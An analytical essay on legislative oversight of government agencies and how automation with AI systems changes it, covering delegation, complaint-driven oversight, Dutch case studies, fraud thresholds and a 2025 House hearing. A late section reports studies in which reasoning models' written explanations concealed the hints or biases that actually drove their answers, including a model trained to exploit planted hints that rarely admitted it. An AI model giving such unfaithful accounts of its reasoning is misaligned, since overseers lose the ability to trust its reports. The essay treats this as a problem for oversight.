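# Does automating government agencies with AI make them easier or harder to oversee?

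## How legislatures oversee agencies staffed by people

*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore 2023) defines legislative oversight as reviewing, monitoring and supervising how the executive implements public policy. Legislatures also use oversight to correct what the executive gets wrong. Most theories of oversight assume that policy is implemented by people such as caseworkers, inspectors, tax examiners and their managers. Governments now hand part of that work to software, from simple programs that apply fixed rules to AI systems that read files and draft decisions. Whether this makes an agency easier or harder to oversee depends partly on how well legislatures controlled agencies staffed by people, and their record is mixed.

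### Delegation and drift

Legislatures delegate because a few hundred members with modest staffs cannot rule on millions of benefit claims or set a safety limit for every chemical. Instead, legislatures write a statute that states the aim, create an agency, and leave the details to people who will learn the field. The US Congress did this in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Commission, its first modern regulatory agency. Caputo (2026) explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that judges and legislators could not handle railroad rates with enough speed or sophistication, so the task went to experts.

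This expertise also makes agencies harder to oversee. Officials who run a programme every day know which cases are hard, what a rule costs to apply and how often their colleagues skip it, while a committee member sees a budget request and an annual report. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap", in which an agency has to become more sophisticated to solve technical problems but becomes harder for its overseers to understand as it does. Judges have the same difficulty. While the Supreme Court was deliberating over a technical air-pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted that when he got confused enough, he went with the agency.

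Agency drift is the gap between what the legislature wanted and what the agency does. Suppose a statute requires yearly inspections of every high-risk nursing home, but the agency has too few inspectors, so its managers reclassify some homes as medium-risk. The annual report still shows full compliance, and nobody outside the agency has an obvious reason to doubt it. Such drift may come from laziness, disagreement with the policy or sympathy with the industry, but it may equally come from officials honestly interpreting a vague statute in a way no legislator had in mind.

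### Patrols and alarms

In the early 1980s many scholars thought that Congress neglected oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that these scholars had looked for "police-patrol" oversight and missed the "fire-alarm" kind. In police-patrol oversight, the legislature or its auditors look for problems themselves, usually by examining a sample of an agency's work. In fire-alarm oversight, the legislature waits for affected people, interest groups, courts or the press to report a problem before responding. This works only if citizens have been given some means of finding or reporting problems, such as access to records, a right to sue or an office that accepts complaints.

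McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. A patrol spends time on programmes where nothing is wrong, and because it only samples, it can still miss the violation that hurts a member's supporters. Few voters thank a politician for fixing something they never noticed, but a constituent whose complaint gets results will remember it. With alarms, complainants and courts also pay for much of the searching that the legislature would fund in a patrol. McCubbins and Schwartz added a less cynical reason, which is that statutes are often vague and legislators have to work out what they meant when they face a concrete complaint.

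Oversight that relies on complaints works only if somebody knows about the harm and is able to raise it. A company that loses a licence notices at once and has lawyers, but a pensioner whom an agency underpays by $20 a month may never find out. When an agency drifts toward leniency, as with the nursing homes, the regulated businesses know the most about it and are the least likely to complain.

Legislators must also judge whether to believe an alarm, since a group that lost out under a decision has reason to protest whether or not the agency broke the law. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines when a legislator can learn something from a third party. The question was part of a larger dispute over whether delegating power amounts to giving it away, in which some scholars assumed that expert officials would systematically mislead legislators and others that oversight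 was enough to stop them. The paper concludes that a complaint is informative if the complainant wants roughly what the legislator wants, if lying brings a penalty, or if complaining takes enough money or effort that nobody would do it over a trifle. A lawsuit is therefore better evidence than a web form. But a legislature that makes complaining expensive to filter out trivial complaints will also silence people with small losses and no money, so it cannot maximise both the number of alarms and their credibility.

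Steven Balla and Christopher Deering tested McCubbins and Schwartz's theory in 2013 by sorting congressional hearings into patrols and alarms. They found that patrols were more common, although the theory says legislators prefer alarms. But hearings are a poor measure of how often legislators respond to alarms. Selin and Moore point out that a hearing takes months or years to prepare and is the most theatrical form of oversight; one former staffer told them that "hearings aren't really about oversight, they're about politics". Committees also commission evaluations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit institution, have their own staff review documents, and intervene informally in particular cases. If a member answers a constituent's alarm by phoning the agency, a count of hearings misses it. Balla and Deering's result is therefore good evidence that Congress patrols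 more than McCubbins and Schwartz expected, but weak evidence about how often it answers alarms.

Committees also monitor some agencies more closely than others. McGrath's *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control* (2013) argues that committees hold oversight hearings mainly when an agency's policy preferences differ from their own and when hearings are easy for them to hold. *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) notes that committees tend to pay less attention to the executive branch when their own party holds the White House. An agency that the majority favors can therefore stray from its mandate for some time before a committee looks into it.

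Legislatures also exert control in advance through procedural constraints, which are steps the law requires an agency to take before or while it acts, such as inviting public comment or writing down its reasons. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that such procedures reduce an agency's information advantage over elected politicians and help those politicians reassert control.

### Four steps of accountability

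An agency's duty to be accountable has four steps. The agency discloses what it did, then explains why. Someone with authority judges the explanation. Finally, the agency repairs the harm, or those responsible are punished. Each step depends on the ones before it, and an agency can complete the early steps well without any correction or punishment following.

Selin and Moore describe a case that shows how badly legislative oversight can go even when no software is involved. In July 2019 the news organisation ProPublica exposed a secret Facebook group, created in 2016 for roughly 9,500 current and former Border Patrol agents, where members joked about migrants' deaths. The House oversight committee opened an investigation and fought the Trump administration over witnesses and unredacted records. It published its findings more than two years later, after a change of president, in a staff report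 and without a hearing on the group. Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency, had known about the misconduct for years and had a pattern of leniency towards offenders, so discipline had mostly failed before ProPublica's report alerted Congress. Selin and Moore add that such fights over access are the exception and that the executive usually hands over what committees request.

Caputo distinguishes two kinds of understanding that overseers need. They must be able to follow the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind a decision, and to identify the person or institution responsible for it. Overseers can have one without the other. For example, a file may document every consideration behind a decision that passed through many offices, none of which accepts responsibility for it.

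Punishment also affects officials who never suffer it, because they can see it coming. Let p be the chance that overseers find and prove drift, S the penalty that follows, and g what the official gains by drifting, with S and g in the same units. An official who weighs only expected gains and losses will stay in line if

p × S ≥ g

With p = 0.05 and g = 10, S must be at least 10 / 0.05 = 200, or twenty times the gain. Few penalties in public employment are that large relative to the gain. If the overseer raises p to 0.2, a penalty of 50 is enough. The probability p is the chance that an audit finds the drift multiplied by the chance that investigators then prove who was behind it. If those chances are 25% and 20%, p is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and better auditing alone can raise it to at most 0.2.

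The condition is a simplification. Officials also care about their reputations and about doing the job properly, which is presumably why agencies still function when p is low. The condition also does not cover honest mistakes. An official who misreads a statute gains nothing by it, so no threat will deter the misreading, and the legislature has to rely on correcting it.

Who can impose sanctions depends on a country's constitution. The US Congress can summon officials directly, subpoena documents, cut a budget or rewrite the statute, but it can remove officials only through impeachment. The power to dismiss them otherwise lies within the executive branch. The Supreme Court enlarged the president's share of that power on 29 June 2026, when *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's ability to shield the heads of expert agencies from removal. Caputo reads the ruling as an attempt to make responsibility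 easier to trace, with some loss of expertise.

Parliamentary systems such as those of the Netherlands, Australia and Canada rely on ministerial responsibility. The minister answers to parliament for everything the department does, including things the minister never heard about, and officials who give evidence traditionally do so on the minister's behalf. Parliament can force out a minister, or the whole government, by withdrawing its confidence. But the government normally controls the majority that would have to vote against it, so the partisan leniency that comes and goes in Congress is nearly permanent in a parliament. It is clearer in a parliament who must explain a department's actions, though Congress has easier access to the officials who know about them.

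### Kinds of automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision or shapes one. The term covers four rather different things.

- **Fixed-rule programs** apply conditions that programmers wrote down in advance: if income is below this figure and the applicant has two children, pay that amount. Governments have run them for decades, and they are not AI in the current sense.
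- **Predictive models** find patterns in past cases and produce a score, such as the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Somebody still has to choose the score at which the agency acts.
- **Language models** generate text in response to instructions. They can summarise a medical file or draft a refusal letter, and may word the same answer differently, or give a different answer, on a second attempt.
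- **Agents** are usually language models with access to other software, so that they can carry out a series of steps. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, imagine an assistant that works out what a citizen needs, retrieves the relevant records, fills in a housing-subsidy application and submits it.

When a traditional database query gives a strange result, administrators can trace the logic step by step, but the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even reproduce, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The contrast is less fair when AI is compared with people, since nobody can trace a caseworker's reasoning step by step either. An agency that replaces a fixed-rule program with a language model loses the ability to trace decisions this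 way, but replacing a caseworker with the same model may or may not make decisions harder to explain.

Wuttke and colleagues treat the use of AI as another act of delegation, in which the government hands over a task it cannot fully supervise. They identify three difficulties: understanding how the system decides, taking the work back once the experienced staff have gone, and challenging individual decisions. The software has no interests of its own, so when it departs from what the government wanted, the cause is skewed data, design errors or a badly stated goal. The deterrence condition therefore applies to the officials and suppliers who choose, configure and run a system, and no value of S will improve the behaviour of the program itself.

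Across all four kinds, some systems make decisions that take effect unless a person intervenes, while others advise an official who decides. This distinction matters a good deal in US policy. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. According to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, a use qualifies if the system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal, material or similarly significant effects. The Biden administration's test was wider, covering systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome.

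Brookings found that after the change, agencies downgraded 32 uses in 2025 that they had flagged as risky in 2024, including systems that sort incoming threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of these, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office similarly said that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden rules, objects in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it "can be really hard to tell" whether a system is the principal basis, and that it would be much easier to ask whether it plays any part in the decision. Her position is stronger because an official who accepts 99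 recommendations out of 100 is formally the decision-maker, but how much the official actually decides depends on having time to read them. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes an IT official at the Department of Agriculture who doubts that the department can keep people in that role at all.

### How much AI the US government uses

US agencies must list their AI uses every year, and OMB combines the lists. The 2025 inventory, which OMB updated in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, rebuilt from OMB's data file, has the same totals.

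It is safer to put the number of US federal AI uses deployed or in pilot between 1,480 and 1,818. Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) both give 1,818. AI Analytics counts 1,040 deployed and 440 in pilot, a total of 1,480. It also counts 1,479 in pre-deployment and 314 retired, which leaves 338 with no stage accounted for. Adding those 338 to the 1,480 gives 1,818, so the published figure probably treats them as deployed or in pilot.

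Growth since 2024 is just as easy to overstate. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put it at 105%, based on a 2024 total of 1,757 uses. OMB later raised that total to 2,133, as the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* records, which lowers the increase to 69%. NASA accounted for more than a quarter of that increase, going from 18 reported uses to 425. It told FedScoop that it had changed its reporting but had made no major change in what it did.

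The Department of Veterans Affairs reports 215 of the high-impact uses, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55. The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest list of any agency, at 447 uses, but classifies only two as high-impact. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Agencies write their own entries. The inventory counts uses rather than decisions, so a transcription tool for one office takes up one line, as does a model that scores every claim in a national programme.

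## Where decisions are made once the work is automated

A statute rarely settles an individual case by itself. The official who handles the file usually has some discretion, meaning freedom to choose between lawful courses of action. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that the small choices made by police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face add up to their agency's real policy. Police officers see far more offences than they could make arrests for, so each decides which to overlook. Prison guards write up inmates for "silent insolence", such as a dirty look, and the guard decides what counts. More rules do not necessarily reduce this discretion. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could be expected to follow only the most basic of them.

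Front-line work can therefore drift from official policy without any manager planning it. Staff with too many cases invent shortcuts, and managers may tolerate a shortcut that breaks the rules because the office could not cope without it. A legislature would have to find out what thousands of people do all day to learn what its policy amounts to in practice. Lipsky doubted that anyone could remove front-line workers' discretion, because some situations are too complicated for a script and because the public wants officials to respond to individual circumstances. He did not think society was ready to leave such decisions to "machines and programmed formats". In the later expanded edition, he argued that managers can bring front-line work into line with public purposes and regularly do.

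### From the front desk to the design team

Some of this work suited a program very well. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes two Dutch agencies, one paying student grants and the other collecting traffic fines, where front-line officials had almost disappeared. Both agencies used programs that followed fixed rules, not AI.

Student-grant officials once knew their applicants personally and had wide discretion. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education. In the mid-1960s the agency brought in computers to store records and print letters. To automate each step, it had to standardise the one before, because a program can print a standard decision only if somebody has defined the standard cases.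 By the early 1980s officials were pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a detailed new statute in 1986, the computer made the decision without them, and a person looked at the application only if the student objected.

Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign was missing. Under the system introduced that year, a camera recorded the number plate, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer let the prosecutor reduce it for a missing sign.

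Bovens and Zouridis saw real gains in automation, because a program's decisions are not influenced by seeing who has come by car. But somebody still had to decide what the statute meant, and that decision now applied to everybody. The people who built the student-grant system coded a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis thought that building such a system came close to legislating. Dutch politicians had approved the budgets and the legal changes, but they never openly debated whether they wanted the transformation.

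Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found that the shift had gone further. In 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions, and they decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The remaining tax officials saw the returns that built-in fraud-risk rules had set aside for them, so the system's designers also decided where human judgement would apply. At the traffic-fine agency, a small group of developers in a separate building proposed changes to the software. They had no formal authority to make decisions, but in practice they steered much of the development.

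The Dutch studies also suggest that fixed-rule programs are not always easy to trace. Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules in the child-benefit and tax systems virtually untraceable, even for IT experts, because the agencies had kept adding to old programs for years. An old, poorly documented program can be about as hard to trace as a complicated model.

Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found in 2007 that front-line staff still had some discretion after automation, but that it became harder to see. An official who types the facts into a system can slant them to get the result she wants. Anyone overseeing the agency then has to examine both the system's design and the data entry, and the file will show only a routine automated decision.

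### The new points of choice

Predictive models and language models add choices that a fixed-rule program does not involve. Caputo wants agencies to document, among other things, what data a system learned from, how it has changed and who may authorise changes. Practice varies between agencies, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Choice | What it settles | Who usually controls it | Does a legislature normally see it? |
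|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What counts as success, such as catching fraud or paying quickly | Senior managers, with designers who turn the aim into something measurable | The broad aim, in the statute; seldom the measurable version |
| Legal definitions in code | What a vague term such as "income" means in practice | Legal staff and programmers | Only if a lawsuit or audit brings it up |
| Training data | Which past cases a model learns from | Data analysts or a supplier | Rarely |
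| Threshold | The score at which the agency acts | Programme managers and analysts | Rarely |
| Prompt | The standing instructions that a language model receives | A small team in the agency or at a contractor | Almost never |
| Model version | Which edition of the model handles the cases | Often the supplier | Almost never |
| Rules for exceptions | Which cases go to a person | Managers and analysts | Hardship clauses in a statute, but not the software's own flags |

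Zouridis and colleagues point out that a minister or senior manager must still formally approve each new application or link between databases. But a minister can approve a software update without knowing that it narrows the definition of income. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that parliament should be able to check and adjust how an agency turns a statute into code, perhaps with the national audit office's help.

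Thresholds show how much politics a technical setting can contain. Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a claim is fraudulent. Investigating a fraudulent claim saves L, while investigating an honest one costs C. An investigation is worthwhile on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

Suppose L is $3,000 and C is $1,000, made up of $200 of staff time and $800 for the honest claimant's trouble. The threshold is then 1,000 / 4,000 = 25%. If the agency counts only its staff time, the threshold falls to 200 / 3,200 = 6.25%. Among claims right at the threshold, the agency now investigates 15 honest people for every fraud, up from three. The statute has not changed, and a legislator who saw the 6.25% figure could not tell from it that the agency had valued the claimants' trouble at zero.

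### How consistent are human officials?

Hidden choices of this kind make oversight worse only if the officials' choices were easier to see, and the evidence on disability benefits suggests they often were not. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) reports that some adjudicators at the US Social Security Administration grant benefits 10% of the time and others 90%.

Luck cannot explain a gap of 80 percentage points. If an adjudicator heard 500 cases a year and had an even chance of granting each, the grant rate would fall between about 45% and 55% in nearly every year. Some of the gap may come from differences among claimants, because the rates cover whole caseloads and not rulings on the same file. The two rates are also extremes, so they do not show how much typical adjudicators differ. Even so, a gap this large leaves a lot of room for adjudicators' own views, and Congress chose neither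 rate. Each claimant meets only one adjudicator, so the disparity cannot be seen until someone collects the statistics.

A fixed-rule program would remove this kind of inconsistency because it always gives the same answer for the same facts, but a language model might not, because its answers can vary.

### One shared error or many separate ones

Consistency has a drawback. Suppose an agency decides 1,000,000 cases a year using 1,000 officers, who handle 1,000 cases each. Each officer has an independent 2% chance of misreading a certain rule, and any officer who misreads it gets all 1,000 cases wrong. On average 20 officers misread it, so about 20,000 cases go wrong. The standard deviation is 1,000 × √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4,400 cases, so in most years between 11,000 and 29,000 cases go wrong.

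If one system with the same 2% chance of misreading the rule replaces the officers, the expected number of wrong decisions is still 20,000 a year. But in 98% of years no case goes wrong, and in the other 2% all 1,000,000 do. The standard deviation is now 140,000.

A supervisor who compares officers' results can spot those who misread the rule, because about 980 colleagues are reading it correctly. With one system there are no differing decisions to compare, so a uniform mistake can easily pass for the agency's policy. Complaints, however, are better at exposing the system's error. Suppose one wrongly treated person in 10,000 makes a complaint that leads somebody to re-examine the rule. The officers' 20,000 errors would produce about two such complaints a year, each exposing one officer, so around 18 would remain undetected. The system's error would produce 100 over a full year, all about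 the same fault. An auditor who knows the correct reading could find that fault from a handful of decisions. If the mistake favours claimants, hardly anyone will complain in either case.

The harm depends on how fast the agency reacts. If it takes three months to find and stop the system's error, 250,000 people will have received a wrong decision. The long-run average is still 0.02 × 250,000 = 5,000 a year, well below the officers' 20,000, because most of the officers' errors are never found. But to keep a bad year down to 20,000, the agency would have to stop the system in about a week. Although the system makes fewer errors on average, a three-month failure produces far more at once, which can overwhelm the appeal bodies and help lines that would cope with 20,000 errors spread over a year.

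Repair can be quick if the agency has kept the data and can run the cases again, but Zouridis and colleagues found it was sometimes difficult in the Dutch systems. Staff who withdrew a coded decision could not delete the code, only add a note that it was wrong. Other agencies had meanwhile received the same data for their own decisions, so one error could spread through several programmes.

Assuming that officers make errors independently makes them look more reliable than they are. They attend the same training and read the same circulars, so a mistaken circular can mislead all of them at once. If the correlation between any two officers' errors is just 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 4,400 to about 44,000. Software errors, for their part, usually affect only some cases, which may be those of people with irregular earnings. The error in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated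 welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, was limited in this way but still very large.

### Does automation undo the case for delegation?

Engstrom thinks critics too often compare automated agencies with an ideal that no real agency meets. Human bias is pervasive too, and he argues that although an algorithm can be biased at scale, it is also "perfectible at scale". Caputo explains that when an appeal court corrects one adjudicator out of thousands, it fixes one case and may not change even that adjudicator's later decisions, while a correction to a shared algorithm applies to every case the algorithm handles.

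Engstrom also observes that many of the best-known failures did not involve machine learning. Michigan's MiDAS program, which wrongly flagged thousands of unemployed people for fraud, was a crude algorithm, and such tools were often lists of if-then rules. The Social Security Administration's Insight System, by contrast, uses machine learning to find errors in judges' draft decisions. This contrast is good evidence that sophisticated methods are not the main danger. However, the difference in the tools' records may be due more to their roles than to their methods, because MiDAS flagged people for fraud, while Insight checks the work of a judge who still decides the case.

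Engstrom's strongest example of automation making oversight easier is enforcement. When hundreds of inspectors each choose targets on a hunch, nobody can reconstruct why they chose one firm over another. US courts have given this as one reason for declining to review such choices. With a scoring model, an overseer at least has one thing to examine. Engstrom expects courts to keep refusing to examine it, so the model would mainly help legislatures and auditors who ask to see it.

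Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, object on different grounds. They argue that expertise and quick response to changing conditions justify delegating authority to agencies, and that automation removes this justification by giving up both. An agency that cannot explain or adjust its own software has no obvious claim to decide in the legislature's place. They would still let agencies adopt tools that strengthen expertise and responsiveness. They also write, in a line Engstrom quotes, that automation trades "the possibility of human bias for the guarantee of systemic bias". "Guarantee" is too strong, since a shared system may also be right in every case.

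Who is right depends largely on what happens to the experts. If an agency keeps people who understand the system and can change it, their knowledge now shapes a million decisions, and they may be able to correct a setting in a day, while retraining 1,000 officers would take months. If the agency buys a system and lets those people go, Calo and Citron are right. Engstrom himself worries most about the thousands of small government units that lack the skill to supervise their tools, and Calo and Citron's argument fits those units best. It fits less well where officials applied their expertise as unevenly as the disability adjudicators did.

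Automating decisions may remove useful human judgment even when the software works well. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) warn that AI could reduce the variety of moral outlooks within an agency and leave it less able to resist extreme policies. They draw on earlier work arguing that officials with different outlooks correct one another and sometimes question their instructions. An elected majority, however, may see that resistance as officials departing from their mandate. Coglianese, a specialist in administrative law, similarly suggests that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions but less empathic, though he cautions against overstating the empathy of existing bureaucracies.

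### Three kinds of agency work

The answer also depends on the kind of work. Caputo divides it into routine adjudication, technical rulemaking and choices between competing values, and he is most optimistic about the first. In routine adjudication, the agency applies fairly definite criteria to large numbers of people, so overseers can estimate error rates and one correction can reach every case. Engstrom's comparison with real officials is strongest for this kind of work.

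However, Caputo's example of routine work is disability benefits, and the grant rates of 10% and 90% suggest that the criteria are less definite than he assumes. If experienced adjudicators disagree that much, automating the work means choosing whose reading of the statute will apply to everyone. That may be better than leaving it to chance, but it is a policy decision, and analysts may be the ones making it when they select which past rulings a model should learn from.

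In technical rulemaking, such as setting air-quality standards, an agency combines scientific evidence with economic analysis to write one rule for everybody. A mistake in the rule affects everyone even when people write it, so the contrast between 1,000 officers and one system mostly disappears. Whether anyone can follow the reasoning matters more. Caputo notes that a recent revision of the US standard for fine-particle pollution took three years to change one number and came with a 200-page preamble. AI could help outsiders work through such a record, but it cannot settle contested science. Calo and Citron's objection is strongest here because Congress delegated these questions to get expert judgement.

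Caputo thinks that when a decision involves a choice between values, such as drug safety and patients' access to treatment, AI should set out the options and leave the decision to people. Otherwise there is a risk of "values laundering", in which a political choice looks like a neutral calculation. The 6.25% fraud threshold was also a choice between values, though the programme seemed routine. A legislature could take back that choice by setting in statute how many honest claimants an agency may investigate for each fraud it catches.

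## Hearings: who can answer for a machine's decision

A committee can summon someone to a hearing and ask why an agency investigates every claim with a 6.25% chance of fraud. The hearing makes the agency explain itself in public to the people who set its budget, although the staffer whom Selin and Moore interviewed thought hearings were mostly politics.

### What a committee gets from people

Suppose a caseworker denies a disability claim and a member of Congress takes an interest. A committee can call the head of the agency to testify under oath and demand the file, the office's guidance and emails between staff. If her answer is vague, a member can rephrase the question and check what she says against the emails. The caseworker will probably never appear, but his name is on the file and his supervisor can explain what instructions he had. The committee can't fire anyone, but a humiliating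 hearing can damage an official's career. Perjury and knowingly false statements to Congress each carry up to five years in prison.

The threat of prison does little to deter officials from lying to Congress, because convictions are so rare. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it belongs to the same executive branch as the officials who testify. In 2007, P. J. Meitl found only six convictions since the 1940s. Fear of embarrassment probably keeps more witnesses honest than fear of jail does.

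### Who can appear for a program

If software refused the claim, the committee cannot question whoever made the decision, because nobody did. It can call people who know part of the story:

| Witness | Can usually explain | Usually cannot explain |
|---|---|---|
| Agency head or minister | Why the agency adopted the system and who approved it | How it reached a particular decision |
| Programme manager | The threshold, the rules for exceptions and the complaints so far | How the model turns a file into a score |
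| Agency's technical staff | The data, prompts, tests and known faults | The policy reasons behind settings they were told to use, or the inside of a model the agency bought |
| Supplier | How it built and tested the model, and what changed between versions | How the agency used the model |

The supplier, the programme manager, the technical staff and the agency head can all tell the truth and still leave the committee without an answer. Imagine that a supplier updates its model in March and refusals rise by a fifth. The supplier testifies that it announced the update and that customers choose their own thresholds. The programme manager set the threshold two years ago, and nobody told him that the new version would score people differently. The technical staff checked that the update ran properly but did not count refusals, because nobody had asked them to. The agency head approved the system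 before any of this happened. None of them chose to refuse more people. Responsibility also becomes unclear in human agencies when a case passes through six offices, but there the committee can at least find the person who said no.

The minister or agency head is still formally responsible for the software but may know very little about it. Programmers may know more about the policy than she does, but committees seldom call them to testify. In a podcast interview, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes an experiment by Lisa Shay and her colleagues. They divided 52 programmers into three groups and asked them to write software that would apply a speed limit to the same real driving data. One group was to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. The groups'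 programs issued very different numbers of tickets. The programmers had to decide whether three seconds over the limit counts, and whether speeding twice within a few miles is one offence or two. An agency head could truthfully testify that such software "applies the speed limit" without mentioning most of what determines who gets a ticket.

### The House hearing of June 2025

Nobody who ran a government system testified when the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform held a hearing on government AI on 5 June 2025. The official transcript, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists five witnesses: the founders of two technology companies, two people from policy organisations, and the security expert Bruce Schneier.

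Democrats mainly wanted to know about DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led. Stephen Lynch, their senior member at the hearing, cited reports that DOGE had put Americans' personal data into unvetted AI software and had used Musk's chatbot, Grok, to help with sensitive government decisions. The research institute Data & Society also alleged in a written statement, *Our Statement to the House Oversight Committee*, that DOGE had accessed sensitive data unlawfully. None of the five witnesses could confirm or deny this from inside the government. Lynch moved to subpoena Musk, and the Republicans set the motion aside by 21 votes to 19. Shontel Brown said she was still waiting for a reply to a letter demanding an investigation. Jasmine Crockett complained that nobody from the administration or DOGE had appeared before the committee in the five months since the new Congress began.

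Melanie Stansbury asked what the Commerce Department would buy with $500 million that a pending bill set aside for its computer systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied that he did not know, which was fair because he did not work at the department. An official with ordinary knowledge of the department could have said what the money was for and whether anybody was using Grok, so this failure and the others that day had nothing to do with AI's complexity.

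The most useful exchange on responsibility concerned a federal health report. Robert Garcia quoted press coverage saying that at least seven of the report's sources did not exist, and he suspected that somebody had used AI to write it. Schneier told him to "put the blame where it belongs", with the person who put their name to the work, as if an intern had drafted it. That rule works well for a report with a secretary's name on the cover, but less well for an automated refusal that nobody signed, or for an official who signs hundreds a day without time to read them.

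Linda Miller, who had spent ten years at the GAO before founding an anti-fraud company, said that many agencies did not know whom they were paying even when no AI was involved, because they send grants to the states and then lose track of the money. Her company had used AI to search the minutes of board meetings and found hundreds of vendors that one agency was paying without knowing it. Without the AI tool, officials could not have told a committee who was receiving that money.

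### Can a system explain itself?

A language model will write an explanation of its decision when asked, and many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text showed what drove the decision, a committee could treat it as a kind of testimony, perhaps better than an official's memory of a case from two years ago.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or an answer key in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and the researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged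 the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In a further experiment, they trained a model in settings where following a planted hint earned a reward even though the answer was wrong. The model learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

A 25% disclosure rate is too low to make any single explanation reliable, but it could be useful across many cases. If an improper factor has swung 20 decisions and each explanation has an independent 25% chance of mentioning it, the chance that all 20 omit it is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Committee staff who read all 20 would almost certainly find the problem. At a 2% disclosure rate, the chance that they would find nothing is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. In both cases the real chance of missing the problem could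 be higher, because a single model may leave out the same factor every time.

In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had commercial and open models screen job applicants, a task that resembles an agency's work, and varied details that signalled race or sex. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning did not show the bias. Karvonen and Marks exposed it by changing the applicant's details and running the case again, as a replay test would.

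People misreport their reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices afterwards by inferring a plausible cause. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that participants in such experiments see only one version of the situation, so they could hardly know what comparing versions would reveal. The objection limits what the studies prove about self-knowledge in general, but a caseworker is in the same position as those participants, because she sees each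 claimant once and never finds out how she would have treated him if he had a different name.

Deeks and her interviewer, Alan Rozenshtein, argued over this comparison. She warned that a system's explanations may be made up, and he replied that people also give false reasons without knowing it. She answered that Congress can question a treasury secretary repeatedly until the truth begins to emerge, which would be harder with a machine as the witness. She is right about explanations, though for a slightly different reason. Anyone can question a language model repeatedly, but each reply is new text that, like the first, may be made up. A secretary's second answer is worth more because a member of Congress can compare it with emails and other people's testimony, and because the secretary has something to lose.

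An official can also report what her superiors told her to do. Nisbett and Wilson never doubted that people could report such things. A language model's equivalent of those instructions is its prompt, and a committee should ask for the prompt itself instead of the model's description of it.

Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for believing a complaint are a good test of whether to believe an AI system's explanation of its decision. A generated explanation takes almost no effort to produce, and no penalty follows if it is false. Putting an official under oath doesn't help much, because she does not commit perjury if she reads out a false explanation from the system and believes it. Investigators may still find the explanation useful as a lead to check.

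### Looking inside the model

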